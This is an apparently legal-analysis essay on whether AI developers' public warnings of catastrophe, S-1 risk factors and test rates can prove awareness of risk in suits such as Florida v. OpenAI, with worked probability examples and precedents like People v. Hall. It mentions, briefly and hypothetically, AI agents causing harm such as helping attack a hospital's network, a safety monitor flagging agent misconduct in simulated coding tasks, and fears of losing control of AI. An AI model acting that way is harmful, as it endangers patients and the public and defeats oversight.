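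| February 2015, his own blog | Sam Altman | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Extinction, caused by a technology that did not yet exist |
| June 2015, a technology conference | Sam Altman | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | The end of the world, at no stated date |
| April 2023, a television interview | Elon Musk | AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" | The collapse of civilisation, with a chance he called small but not trivial |
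| May 2023, a joint statement | Altman, Dario Amodei and hundreds of others | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Extinction, with no probability |
| September 2025, an Axios event in Washington | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" | A range of very bad outcomes for society |
| September 2026, on joining the board of OpenAI's foundation | Paul Christiano | A meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | People losing control of AI "in the very near term" |

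On a podcast in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. He was counting misuse by people or governments and conflicts that AI might provoke, as well as failures of the AI itself, so a war between two countries over AI would count even if no Claude model had played any part in it. People often repeat his figure as a one-in-four chance of human extinction, which he did not say. Musk came closer to estimating extinction in March 2024, while running xAI. He roughly agreed with a forecast of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would end humanity, and added that he thought a good outcome more likely.

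The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the joint statement of May 2023, a single sentence of 22 words. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, and the list of signatories gives their job titles. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not sign. Because the statement is so short, a signatory can't complain that a plaintiff quoted it out of context. But it mentions no probability, date or product, so it proves only that the signatories took the possibility seriously.

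Some less famous remarks would be better evidence. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that there was "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would be able to supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. He named a specific danger and timeframe, and "substantial risk" happens to be the Model Penal Code's wording too. In May 2023 Fox News quoted Altman as saying he was nervous about, among other things, an AI that could "hack into computer systems". That remark would help the families in the hospital case much more than his prediction about the end of the world.

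The quotations also need checking before anyone relies on them in court. Florida and the nonprofits give slightly different versions of Altman's conference remark, and neither cites a recording. The nonprofits' date for his blog post, February 25, matches the blog, while Florida's is off by two weeks. Florida took the conference remark from a 2015 Future of Life Institute post, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, whose title could help Altman's defense.

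Restoring the context changes another of Florida's quotations more. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman keeps guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case "A.I. attacks us". In the 2016 New Yorker profile where he listed these supplies, he also talked about a lethal synthetic virus and nuclear war. Antibiotics would not protect him from an AI, and neither would the potassium iodide on his list, which people take after nuclear accidents. Jurors would remember the gas masks, but the list is almost no evidence of whether Altman foresaw harm from ChatGPT.

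### Getting the words before a jury

The rule against hearsay doesn't exclude an executive's warning, or a system card, if it counts as the defendant's own statement under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), because a defendant has no need to cross-examine itself. The committee that drafted the rule explained that such statements are also exempt from the usual limits on opinions and the requirement of first-hand knowledge. A chief executive's guess about the 2030s can therefore be admitted even though he can't know what will happen, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

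An executive's statement may be admissible against him but not against his company. Altman is a defendant in Florida's suit, so his own words are admissible against him whatever job he held when he spoke. To use them against OpenAI under the federal rule, a plaintiff must generally show either that OpenAI authorised him to speak on the subject, or that he was its agent or employee at the time and the subject fell within his job. A chief executive's description of his company's technology to the Senate easily meets this test, but his comments to a reporter about his personal survival supplies may not.

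Florida's evidence code is similar, but California's is stricter about employees' statements. Section 1222 of California's Evidence Code requires the speaker to have had authority to make statements for the company on that subject. Courts there usually look for a senior position, so Amodei's warnings would probably count as Anthropic's, while an engineer's social media post would not. The nonprofits filed their suit in San Francisco, where the stricter rule applies.

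Christiano's statement is the most damaging in the table and also the hardest to attribute to OpenAI. *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (Rohrer, 2026) quotes him as adding that he does not think OpenAI is "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". Unlike the other speakers, he was talking about one company and whether its response was adequate. California's suit attributes the same phrase about loss of control to current and former employees. Christiano is both a former OpenAI researcher and a new board member, and how a court treats his words could depend on whether his appointment had taken effect when he spoke. If it had not, he was speaking as an outsider. Even if it had, OpenAI could argue that a single director has no authority to speak for the company.

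Even then, a plaintiff could offer the statement only to show that the warning reached OpenAI. The same is true of the statement by Jacob Coxon, another former OpenAI researcher, whom Florida quotes as saying that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Both men spoke in September 2026, so their statements could not have warned anyone about earlier harm.

A statement that the hearsay rule does not exclude must also be relevant. The standard under Rule 401 is low, since the evidence need only make an important fact somewhat more or less likely. Rule 403 allows the judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion "substantially" outweighs its value as proof.

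In a suit over a teenager's suicide, Altman's remark about the end of the world would be very weak evidence that OpenAI understood the danger to that boy. It might well persuade jurors that Altman gambles with other people's lives, and they might punish him for that instead, so a judge could reasonably exclude it. In the hospital case, a judge should admit the remark about hacking into computer systems because it is much closer to what happened and much less inflammatory.

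Judges can also admit a statement for one purpose and tell jurors to ignore it for any other. A defendant's arguments at trial can make a remark more relevant. If an OpenAI witness testified that nobody at the company had imagined its technology could kill people, the plaintiff could rebut this with the statement that Altman signed in May 2023.

The meaning of Altman's testimony to the Senate that month would be open to dispute even if a court admitted it as evidence. He said his worst fear was that "we" would cause significant harm to the world, and explained that he meant "the field, the technology, the industry". A plaintiff would stress the "we", but the defence would point to the explanation, especially in a court that follows the Eleventh Circuit in asking whether the defendant knew that his own acts were dangerous.

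### Statements older than the company

Altman made both of his 2015 remarks while he was president of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and before he and others founded OpenAI that December. He could not have been speaking as OpenAI's employee, so the remarks are his and not the company's. A plaintiff could still offer them against OpenAI as evidence of what Altman believed, and argue that he still held that belief at OpenAI. Courts often attribute to a company what an officer already knew when he joined, provided he still had it in mind and it mattered to his work.

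It is harder to show that Altman still had the risk in mind when OpenAI released ChatGPT, seven years after the remarks, or GPT-4o, nearly nine years after them. People change their minds in that time, particularly about a technology that turned out differently from what most of them expected. Florida's complaint contains some evidence that Altman did. It quotes him saying at a TED conference in April 2025 that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low". Florida uses the quote to show that he was complacent, and notes that he said it on the day Adam Raine died. But the quote also suggests that he thought the products of the day posed little danger, and under a subjective test that belief would help him, even if it was badly wrong.

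Suppose the haulage owner had told a friend, ten years before he bought his first lorry, that lorries were death traps. That remark would show the jury that he had once thought about the danger of heavy vehicles, but not that he knew anything about the brakes on the lorry in this case.

An old statement becomes more useful when the company later repeats it and acts on it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It wrote that such AI could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Citing reporting in the New Yorker, Florida alleges that OpenAI gave the work only 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on its oldest machines. Florida dates the pledge to 2022. OpenAI later dissolved the team.

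If Florida can prove this, it will have a statement by the company itself, a measure of how much effort the company thought the danger deserved, and a decision to provide far less. That would begin to support a case for conscious disregard. But the case would still be about future superintelligence, and the extra computing power might not have helped the people whom GPT-4o allegedly harmed.

### Risk factors in Anthropic's filing

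A company has to be more careful about exaggerating in a securities filing than a speaker does at a conference. To sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, which includes a list of "risk factors" that could make the shares a bad investment. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review the document and send comments, but the agency doesn't vouch for its accuracy. Investors can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the document is materially false or misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, while directors and officers can defend themselves by proving that they took reasonable care.

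The chief executive, the senior finance officers and a majority of the board must sign an S-1, which makes it unusually good evidence that they knew of the risks it describes. Plaintiffs often struggle to show that a warning reached a company's leaders, but a director who has signed a description of a risk can't easily claim never to have heard of it.

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and the second amended version on November 10. The nonprofits quote a passage from the amended version about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". They say Anthropic warned that the harm could be so great that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

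Whether a risk is substantial depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The quoted passage shows that Anthropic's leaders had considered a very grave harm, but it doesn't estimate the likelihood of such an incident or identify a model or a kind of accident. Because the passage discusses insurance, a plaintiff would also have to deal with Federal Rule of Evidence 411, which bars using the presence or absence of liability insurance to prove that a defendant acted wrongfully. The plaintiff would have to offer the passage as evidence of what the company knew about the size of the possible harm. A judge might admit it and tell the jury to use it only for that purpose.

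Risk factors are also deliberately broad. SEC rules discourage companies from listing dangers that every business faces, but the lawyers who draft the list have good reasons to leave nothing out. A clear warning is a defence if investors later complain about a loss. The warnings matter even more when a company first sells shares to the public, because the statutory protection for predictions doesn't cover that sale. A risk's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that anyone thought it likely.

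A warning that something "could" happen may describe something that has already happened. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), investors alleged that Google's parent company kept referring investors to its general warnings about privacy and security after staff had discovered a bug that exposed users' data. The Ninth Circuit let the main claims go ahead, reasoning that it can be misleading to present a risk as hypothetical once it has come true. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would likewise compare the date of each "may" or "could" statement with the company's internal records.

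Within about a week in November, Anthropic went from warning in its filings that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold to declaring that it had met it. These statements are less dramatic than the passage on insurance, but they describe one measurable development at one company, and the change between them shows that somebody was checking the wording against what Anthropic knew that week. A plaintiff trying to prove awareness of the risk would learn more from the drafts and emails behind that change than from warnings about catastrophe.

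### Florida v. OpenAI and Altman

Florida's June 1 suit relies more heavily on public statements than most suits do. The state pleads the defendants' public statements on its own knowledge and everything else on information and belief. The section headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them" opens with Altman's remark about the end of the world, then covers the supplies, the GPT-4 report and the allegedly rushed testing of GPT-4o. All of these remain allegations.

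The quotation from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the most useful of them because OpenAI was describing its own product, after building it, and the danger it described resembles the harm in Florida's leading example. OpenAI wrote that, when given unsafe input, the model might produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". In Florida's example, the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and when the student union would be busiest.

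But Florida's shortened quotation changes the passage's meaning. It uses an ellipsis to join the words "As with prior GPT models" to the warning about crimes, as if OpenAI had admitted that all its models behaved like this. In the report, those words introduce the training that OpenAI used to make its models behave better, and the warning comes several lines later. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content.

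OpenAI would be entitled to have the jury hear the whole passage. The passage would still be a warning, because OpenAI wrote that the problem remained after the training. A stronger defence would be that asking when a building is busy isn't obviously unsafe input. Rohrer notes that OpenAI has already said ChatGPT only answered the gunman's questions and did not encourage him.

Florida's gross negligence claim comes closest to recklessness. It alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of the great danger posed by ChatGPT, and that they acted with "conscious disregard" of the consequences. Those phrases are in tension, since nobody can consciously disregard a danger he merely should have noticed. Florida's courts allow the combination to some extent. They usually require a clear and present danger, actual or imputed knowledge of it, and conscious disregard of the possible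 consequences. The state can therefore plead now that the defendants knew or should have known, and see which the internal documents support.

A prediction that AI will end the world at some unknown date doesn't fit the phrase "clear and present danger" well, and Florida's lawyers seem to have recognized this. Their gross negligence claim relies on warnings from OpenAI's own scientists and on the launch of GPT-4o. They mention extinction in a separate claim for defective design, alleging that the defendants knew of ChatGPT's potential to cause harm, "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity". A design claim of this kind doesn't require proof of awareness. The complaint's next paragraph begins "More immediately" and turns to advice about self-harm and violence, the main subject of the case.

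Much of the money at stake doesn't depend on awareness either. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and a violation is wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, has talked of penalties of "potentially up to billions of dollars", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for minors into its products. Awareness would matter most for punitive damages. The state reserves the right to seek them in its gross negligence claim, but its list of requested relief already includes them. The defendants may object, because Florida requires a plaintiff to point to supporting evidence before asking for punitive damages.

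So far the courts have dealt only with whether the case belongs in state or federal court. Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* that the case was before Cannon in July, while Florida was trying to return it to state court. Florida had succeeded by mid-September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

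On September 28 Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. The motion relies on the risk of extinction much more heavily than the complaint does. Florida describes ChatGPT as a service that the defendants "themselves concede poses an existential risk", and calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

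The word "concede" exaggerates the public record. Altman's blog post and OpenAI's superalignment announcement were about AI far more capable than people, not the ChatGPT that Floridians use today. Uthmeier made a similar leap when he said that OpenAI had admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

Florida's better argument rests on what OpenAI said and did that September. Its motion cites an OpenAI essay, "An Alien Mind", and an open letter from 1,300 people who work in the industry, both of which call for enforced slowdowns if necessary. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state wrote, as quoted in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had also just paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. For a harm in October, the pause would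 be much stronger evidence of awareness than anything Altman said in 2015, because OpenAI had taken a current danger seriously enough to stop work. It would also be good evidence that the company was responding to that danger.

OpenAI replied that it wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The distinction is fair, because a company can call for safety rules across its industry without admitting that its own product is faulty.

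Talk of extinction is less out of place in a request for an injunction than in a claim for damages. A judge considering an injunction decides whether serious harm is likely and whether money could repair it afterwards. There is no jury that such talk might prejudice, and the state doesn't have to prove what anybody knew, but it must show that the danger is close enough to justify an order now. Florida cites reports of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker and Lotz note that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

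### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On November 12 the four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The nonprofits seek an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law and do not have to prove recklessness.

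A plaintiff suing for recklessness needs to show that Amodei believed there was a serious danger, and the accuracy of his 25 per cent estimate matters less. The nonprofits, however, need to show that the danger is real. After summarising the developers' predictions of catastrophe, they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The rule on opposing parties' statements lets them use these predictions as evidence of the danger itself, but a chief executive's forecast isn't necessarily reliable. The nonprofits say that science and independent experts support the warnings, and they will probably need those experts in court. A judge decides claims under this law without a jury, so the worry about inflaming jurors largely disappears.

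The complaint often refers to "Defendants" as a group, but each company's statements are admissions only against that company. Amodei's estimate, for example, is evidence against Anthropic but not Google. Against Google, the nonprofits cite a 2025 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers wrote of harms that "permanently destroy humanity". That phrase helps define severe harm in the paper and is not a prediction. Against Meta, they have Zuckerberg's acknowledgement of "many important concerns", including the need to keep control of superintelligence so that it "serves rather than endangers us". Musk made his remark about the demon about nine years before he founded xAI. The evidence is strongest against Anthropic and OpenAI, largely because their leaders have talked most openly about the danger.

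The nonprofits may also lose before the court considers the evidence. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about, and fear of a future catastrophe is not such a loss. If the suit goes ahead, it could still help a later plaintiff prove recklessness. The nonprofits allege that the developers "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", although they don't have to prove this to win. Discovery on that allegation could produce test results and messages about particular models, which would be much more useful to a plaintiff with an actual injury than another prediction of catastrophe.

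## When a probability amounts to a substantial risk

A plaintiff who has proved that a developer's leaders were aware of a danger may also have a number for it. The number may be a rate from the company's own tests, such as one harmful act in every 100,000 sessions, or a personal estimate, such as Amodei's 25 per cent chance that things go very badly. A rate of one in 100,000 can mean hundreds of victims if enough people use the product, though jurors may well find it reassuring. The 25 per cent estimate may well terrify them, but it is a chance of disaster for society and may imply only a tiny chance that one particular model causes it.

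### From a test rate to a number of harms

Take an invented developer whose agent does something harmful in one session out of 100,000, and suppose that customers run 50 million sessions in a year. The expected number of harms is the number of sessions, N, multiplied by the chance of harm in each, p:

N × p = 50,000,000 × 0.00001 = 500

This is an average. The real total might be 470 or 530.

The company may also want to know how likely the agent is to harm anyone at all. The chance that one session passes without harm is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one harm is whatever remains:

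1 − (1 − p)^N

| Sessions | Expected harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | About 1 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | About 10 per cent |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | More than 99.99 per cent |
| 50,000,000 | 500 | Practically certain |

A company that tried its agent on a few thousand customers would probably see no harm, and might honestly believe the agent is safe. It could then cause hundreds of harms by offering the same agent to everyone.

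The formula for the probability of at least one harm assumes that the sessions are independent, which they may not be. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that criminals discover a trick for misusing the agent, and that it causes 5,000 harms if they do and none if they don't. The expected number of harms is still 500, but there is a 90 per cent chance of no harm at all. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses a set of bets to show why people care about more than the average. Tossing a coin to win 10 or lose 1 has the same expected value as tossing it to win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001, but hardly anyone would consider the bets equivalent. Jurors could reasonably draw a similar distinction between 500 separate harms and a one-in-ten chance of 5,000 at once.

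The rate is usually the weakest part of the calculation. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases in Astra's 54,218 simulated coding tasks, or about one in 1,600. A lawyer could extrapolate that to about 630 serious cases per million tasks, but it is hard to learn from a simulation what share of them would injure someone.

An agent may also pass every test and still cause many harms. If its true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, a company that ran 10,000 tests would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Over 50 million sessions, that rate would produce 15,000 harms. A subjective legal test would protect a developer whose staff honestly did not realise this, but their ignorance would be harder to believe if they included a statistician.

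### Near-certainty that somebody will be hurt

A developer that has calculated the last row of the table is practically certain that its product will harm someone. Courts don't usually treat that kind of certainty as knowledge, though it seems to fit the Model Penal Code's definition. If they did, and one of the 500 harms were a death, a prosecutor might call it murder, since the Code's definition of murder includes knowingly causing a death.

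Kenneth Simons, a law professor, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A person has individualised knowledge if he knows that his conduct will almost certainly harm a particular victim, and statistical knowledge if he knows only that a large activity will almost certainly harm somebody. The law generally treats individualised knowledge as much more blameworthy. A firm that builds skyscrapers can be confident that some of its workers will get hurt, but few people would say that it knowingly injures them.

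Colorado's ski resorts are in a similar position. *Ski Law in Colorado* estimates that about 16,500 injuries a year will need a doctor or a hospital, based on 2.3 accidents per 1,000 visits and about 11 million visits a year. The resorts could make this estimate every autumn before selling any passes. Selling them is still legal, and most skiers would want it to be.

One reason for the distinction is that this kind of certainty comes largely from the number of sessions. If a small company's agent causes harm once in every 1,000 sessions but its customers run only 200, there is only an 18 per cent chance that it will cause any harm, even though it is a hundred times as dangerous per session as the agent in the example. If practical certainty were enough for knowledge, the law would treat the company with the safer product as the worse offender because more people used it. The benefits usually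 grow with the number of users too, so the total number of harms can't by itself show that a developer should have held its product back.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts takes a similar approach to intentional harm in civil cases. It suggests limiting substantial certainty to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group of people in one area. An AI developer could still meet that standard, for example, if its monitoring staff read a customer's plan to shut down a named hospital that night, saw that the agent was already inside the hospital's network, and left the account open because he was a large customer. The staff would know about a single event that threatened a few hundred patients, which could be proved without statistics.

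Statistical knowledge is much more useful for proving recklessness, which doesn't require certainty about the result. A forecast of 500 harms in the company's own files is excellent evidence that its staff were aware of that kind of harm. The main remaining question is whether the company was justified in running the risk. On Simons's approach, a person with statistical knowledge can still be reckless if running the risk was unjustified.

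The forecast would support a strong case for recklessness if engineers had told the developer's managers that a confirmation screen would prevent 450 of the 500 harms and take a week to add, and the managers had refused because customers find such screens annoying. The case would be weak if the company had already reduced the expected number of harms from 20,000 to 500 and nobody knew how to reduce it further.

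### From a forecast about AI to a single release

Amodei's 25 per cent is his estimate of the chance of very bad outcomes for society from anybody's AI. A defendant would dispute the basis for that figure, and even if it is sound, working out the risk of one release from it takes several more steps. In the following example, the 25 per cent is his and every other figure is invented.

Suppose that, if AI goes very badly, there is a 40 per cent chance that the disaster takes the form in the lawsuit, say attacks on hospitals and other essential services. If it does, there is a 30 per cent chance that this company's AI is responsible. If so, there is a 5 per cent chance that the cause is this model, as opposed to an earlier or later one. The chance that this release causes such a disaster is then:

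0.25 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0015

The risk falls from 25 per cent to 10, then 3, and finally 0.15 per cent, or about one in 667. Each figure has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A lawyer who used the company's share of today's AI market for the third figure could be badly wrong, because the worst disasters might come mainly from the most capable models.

| Change to the example | Risk from this release |
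|---|---|
| None | 0.15 per cent |
| Chance that AI goes very badly: 10 per cent instead of 25 | 0.06 per cent |
| Chance of this type of harm: 80 per cent instead of 40 | 0.3 per cent |
| Chance that this company is responsible: 10 per cent instead of 30 | 0.05 per cent |
| Chance that this model is the cause: 50 per cent instead of 5 | 1.5 per cent |
| The three invented figures all high (80, 50 and 20 per cent) | 2 per cent |
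| The three invented figures all low (10, 10 and 1 per cent) | 0.0025 per cent |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 800, although both use Amodei's 25 per cent. In court, the parties would therefore argue mostly about numbers that aren't in his public estimate.

An executive may not have those numbers either. He can sincerely believe in a 25 per cent chance of disaster without having asked how much of that risk comes from the model he is about to release. Or he may have asked and decided that the answer was close to zero, because he expects the danger to come from far more capable systems in five years' time. Under a subjective test, an expert witness can't fill this gap by calculating the risk at trial, because the defendant himself must have held the belief before the harm. If a civil court need only decide whether the risk was obvious, the expert's figures could help, but the executive's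 estimate would add little to them.

People can be aware of a risk without putting a number on it. The haulage owner understood that his brakes could fail on a steep hill, but never worked out the odds. A plaintiff would probably do better to ask the executive at a deposition what he had thought this model might do than to infer a probability from his interviews. If the executive admits he thought it might well help somebody attack a hospital, the plaintiff no longer needs the 25 per cent figure.

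The multiplication also leaves out some of the danger, which is a point in the plaintiff's favour. It counts only harm that is part of a disaster for society. If a model helps a criminal shut down one hospital and four patients die, AI has not gone "really, really badly" in the sense that Amodei meant. The chance of harm on that scale could be far higher than 0.15 per cent, and nobody can work it out from his forecast. A test of the model's hacking ability would be a much better starting point for estimating it.

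### How small a substantial risk can be

Whether 0.15 per cent is substantial depends on more than the percentage. The Colorado Supreme Court's decision in *People v. Hall* (2000), about a skiing accident at Vail, helps show why. On the last day of the 1997 season, Nathan Hall, a lift operator, skied down the mountain after work. Witnesses said he was going very fast, leaning back with his arms out and bouncing from bump to bump. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and couldn't stop. He hit another skier, Allen Cobb, fracturing his skull and killing him.

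Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, but two lower courts found too little evidence for a trial. Judge David Lass accepted that death was possible but did "not find a substantial risk of death in the event of collision" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is careening down the slope a crime?*). The district court reasoned that a risk of death was substantial only if death was "at least more likely than not".

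The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that standard and sent Hall to trial. It held that a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is "well below fifty percent", and that courts must consider how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. In its example, a person who points a revolver loaded with one bullet at somebody's head and pulls the trigger creates a substantial risk of death, although the chance of death is at most one in six. But a fairly high probability of a very minor harm probably isn't a substantial risk.

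The justices also required an exact description of the defendant's conduct. They contrasted "driving a truck" with driving a truck with failing brakes on a highway, which is close to the haulage owner's case. A detective had testified that he knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers at Vail in eleven years, so skiing too fast rarely kills. The court looked instead at Hall's own run, including how long he had been out of control and how much force it took to break the thickest part of Cobb's skull. By the same reasoning, a developer can't defend itself by saying that releasing software rarely kills anyone, and a plaintiff can't rely on the dangers of "building AI". The relevant conduct is the release of a particular model with its particular safeguards, including any gaps in them that the company knew about.

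The one-in-667 risk in the invented example is less than a hundredth of the risk from the revolver, but the release might threaten thousands of people rather than one. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, a 0.15 per cent chance of it amounts to 15 expected deaths, compared with one-sixth of a death for the revolver. The Colorado court did not tell judges to do this multiplication, and they would be unwise to rely on it alone. Almost any action would look reckless if somebody could imagine a one-in-a-billion chance that it would kill everyone on Earth, because that is about eight expected deaths.

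A court that followed *Hall* could still find a 0.15 per cent chance of mass death substantial if the plaintiff could defend the figure. It would be much harder to find a 0.0025 per cent chance substantial. The Model Penal Code's official commentary sets no cut-off either. It treats "substantial" and "unjustifiable" as matters of degree and leaves the jury to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

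Hall's trial also shows that proving a substantial risk doesn't prove awareness of it. The Colorado Supreme Court had decided only that there was enough evidence for a trial, noting that jurors could infer awareness from his training as a ski racer. The jury convicted him of criminally negligent homicide instead of manslaughter, and the state's appeals court upheld the verdict in Judge Vout's *People v. Hall* (2002). Colorado follows the Model Penal Code on this point, so the two crimes involve the same kind of risk and differ in whether the defendant noticed it. The jurors therefore accepted that the risk was substantial, but apparently not all of them were sure that Hall had been aware of it.

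A prosecutor may face another difficulty if nobody has been hurt. In *Hall*, the court wrote that a risk to other people generally was enough. But in *People v. Griego*, Justice Gabriel (2018), writing for the same court, required a danger to some discernible person. The court therefore ruled for a drunk driver charged with attempted reckless manslaughter who, because of the traffic conditions, had put no particular person at risk. The families in the hospital case could easily meet the *Griego* requirement, but it would be a serious obstacle to a charge over a dangerous release that happened to do no harm.

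The Illinois Supreme Court demanded considerably more in a 1990 civil case. Robert Loitz injured his hand when the barrel of his Remington shotgun exploded during a shooting competition. Remington already knew of 94 explosions that had injured people using the same model, and a jury awarded Loitz $75,000 in compensation and $1.6 million in punitive damages. The court threw out the punitive award, although it thought the evidence was enough to show negligence. Remington had made more than 3 million of the barrels, so the court put the accident rate at about 0.003 per cent, and it added that the number of times people had used the guns also mattered.

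Besides pointing to the low rate, Remington could say that it honestly didn't believe the gun was defective, because it had investigated all 94 accidents and blamed each on ammunition that produced too much pressure. The legal standard was also demanding, since Illinois reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Even so, one justice wrote in a separate opinion in *Loitz v. Remington Arms Co., Inc* that the evidence of the 94 explosions would have been enough by itself.

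Lawyers for the invented AI developer would certainly cite the majority. Its 500 harms in 50 million sessions come to 0.001 per cent, about a third of Remington's rate. But this compares a session that may last an hour with a shotgun barrel that may last for decades. If each customer runs 1,000 sessions a year, the developer has 50,000 customers, and about one in a hundred of them will suffer a harm. Both rates are correct, and jurors ought to see them together, along with the total of 500, because a company that can choose the unit can make almost any risk look small. The plaintiff could add that Remington blamed the ammunition, whereas this developer had measured its own agent's failures.

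### When a risk is unjustifiable

A good enough purpose can justify even a very large risk. The Colorado court added a figure to the Code's example of a surgeon, whose operation might have a 75 per cent chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. That risk is far greater than the risk from the revolver, but the person with the revolver has no good reason to pull the trigger. The court also required a gross deviation from reasonable care, so a decision on which careful developers might disagree would not meet the standard.

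An AI developer's position is usually weaker than the surgeon's in one respect. The surgeon's patient faces the risk in the hope of staying alive, but the people endangered by an AI developer's product may have nothing to gain from it. For example, if an attacker uses a model to take down a hospital's computers, the patients there may never have heard of the model.

The developer may argue, perhaps correctly, that a rival would soon have released something just as dangerous. But the haulage owner could not excuse himself by saying that another firm would have taken the job with equally bad brakes. The developer would have a much better argument if it could show that its release had made people safer, for example because hospitals had used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks before attackers found them.

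## The defence that the statements were speculative

If a developer's chief executive has estimated the probability of a catastrophe, the developer will almost certainly argue in court that the estimate was speculative. This defence covers at least seven different arguments, which challenge different parts of a recklessness case. Some would defeat a plaintiff whose only evidence was the executive's estimate. Others sound persuasive, but a developer that makes them concedes much of what the plaintiff needs.

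No developer appears to have set out the whole defence in a public court filing by early December 2026. OpenAI has come closest, in its motion to dismiss the suit over the Florida State University shooting and in its public answers to Florida and California. No court appears to have ruled on what OpenAI's leaders knew. A federal judge returned Florida's suit to state court in September on jurisdictional grounds, holding that relying on violations of a federal law did not bring state consumer claims under the federal court's jurisdiction, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

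### No mechanism, model or victim

The defence's best argument is that the developer did not know about the particular risk that caused the harm. Amodei's 25 per cent estimate does not specify what would go wrong, which model would cause it or who would get hurt. If patients die because a criminal used a Claude model to shut down a hospital, Anthropic can say that Amodei was worried about something else, and he may well have been. A court that followed the Eleventh Circuit would probably find that an estimate covering every developer's AI does not prove knowledge of the specific risk, however high the estimate was.

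OpenAI has made a narrower version of this argument. In May 2026 the widow of a man who died in the Florida State University shooting sued the company, claiming that it "knew this would happen" (Martin, 2026). OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned. According to Law360's summary of the motion, it also argued that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting.

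The two sides may mean different things by "this". It could mean that this particular student would open fire near the student union that day, or that sooner or later somebody would plan a shooting with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's answer addresses the first meaning well but barely addresses the second. The second is the statistical knowledge that Kenneth Simons describes, which can be enough for recklessness. The widow says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to get involved, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Her remedy also fits the second meaning, because OpenAI could have built it without knowing any gunman's name.

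OpenAI also told reporters that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" containing information that anyone could find in public sources. This is a reasonable argument that a single answer adds little danger. It is less convincing if, as Florida alleges, the gunman asked a series of questions about weapons, ammunition and crowds, because together those questions are much more alarming than any one of them.

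OpenAI could win on either of two issues without any ruling on what it knew. A company with no duty to warn isn't liable for failing to warn, even if it knew a great deal. The parties also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI's conduct, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has told the court it doesn't.

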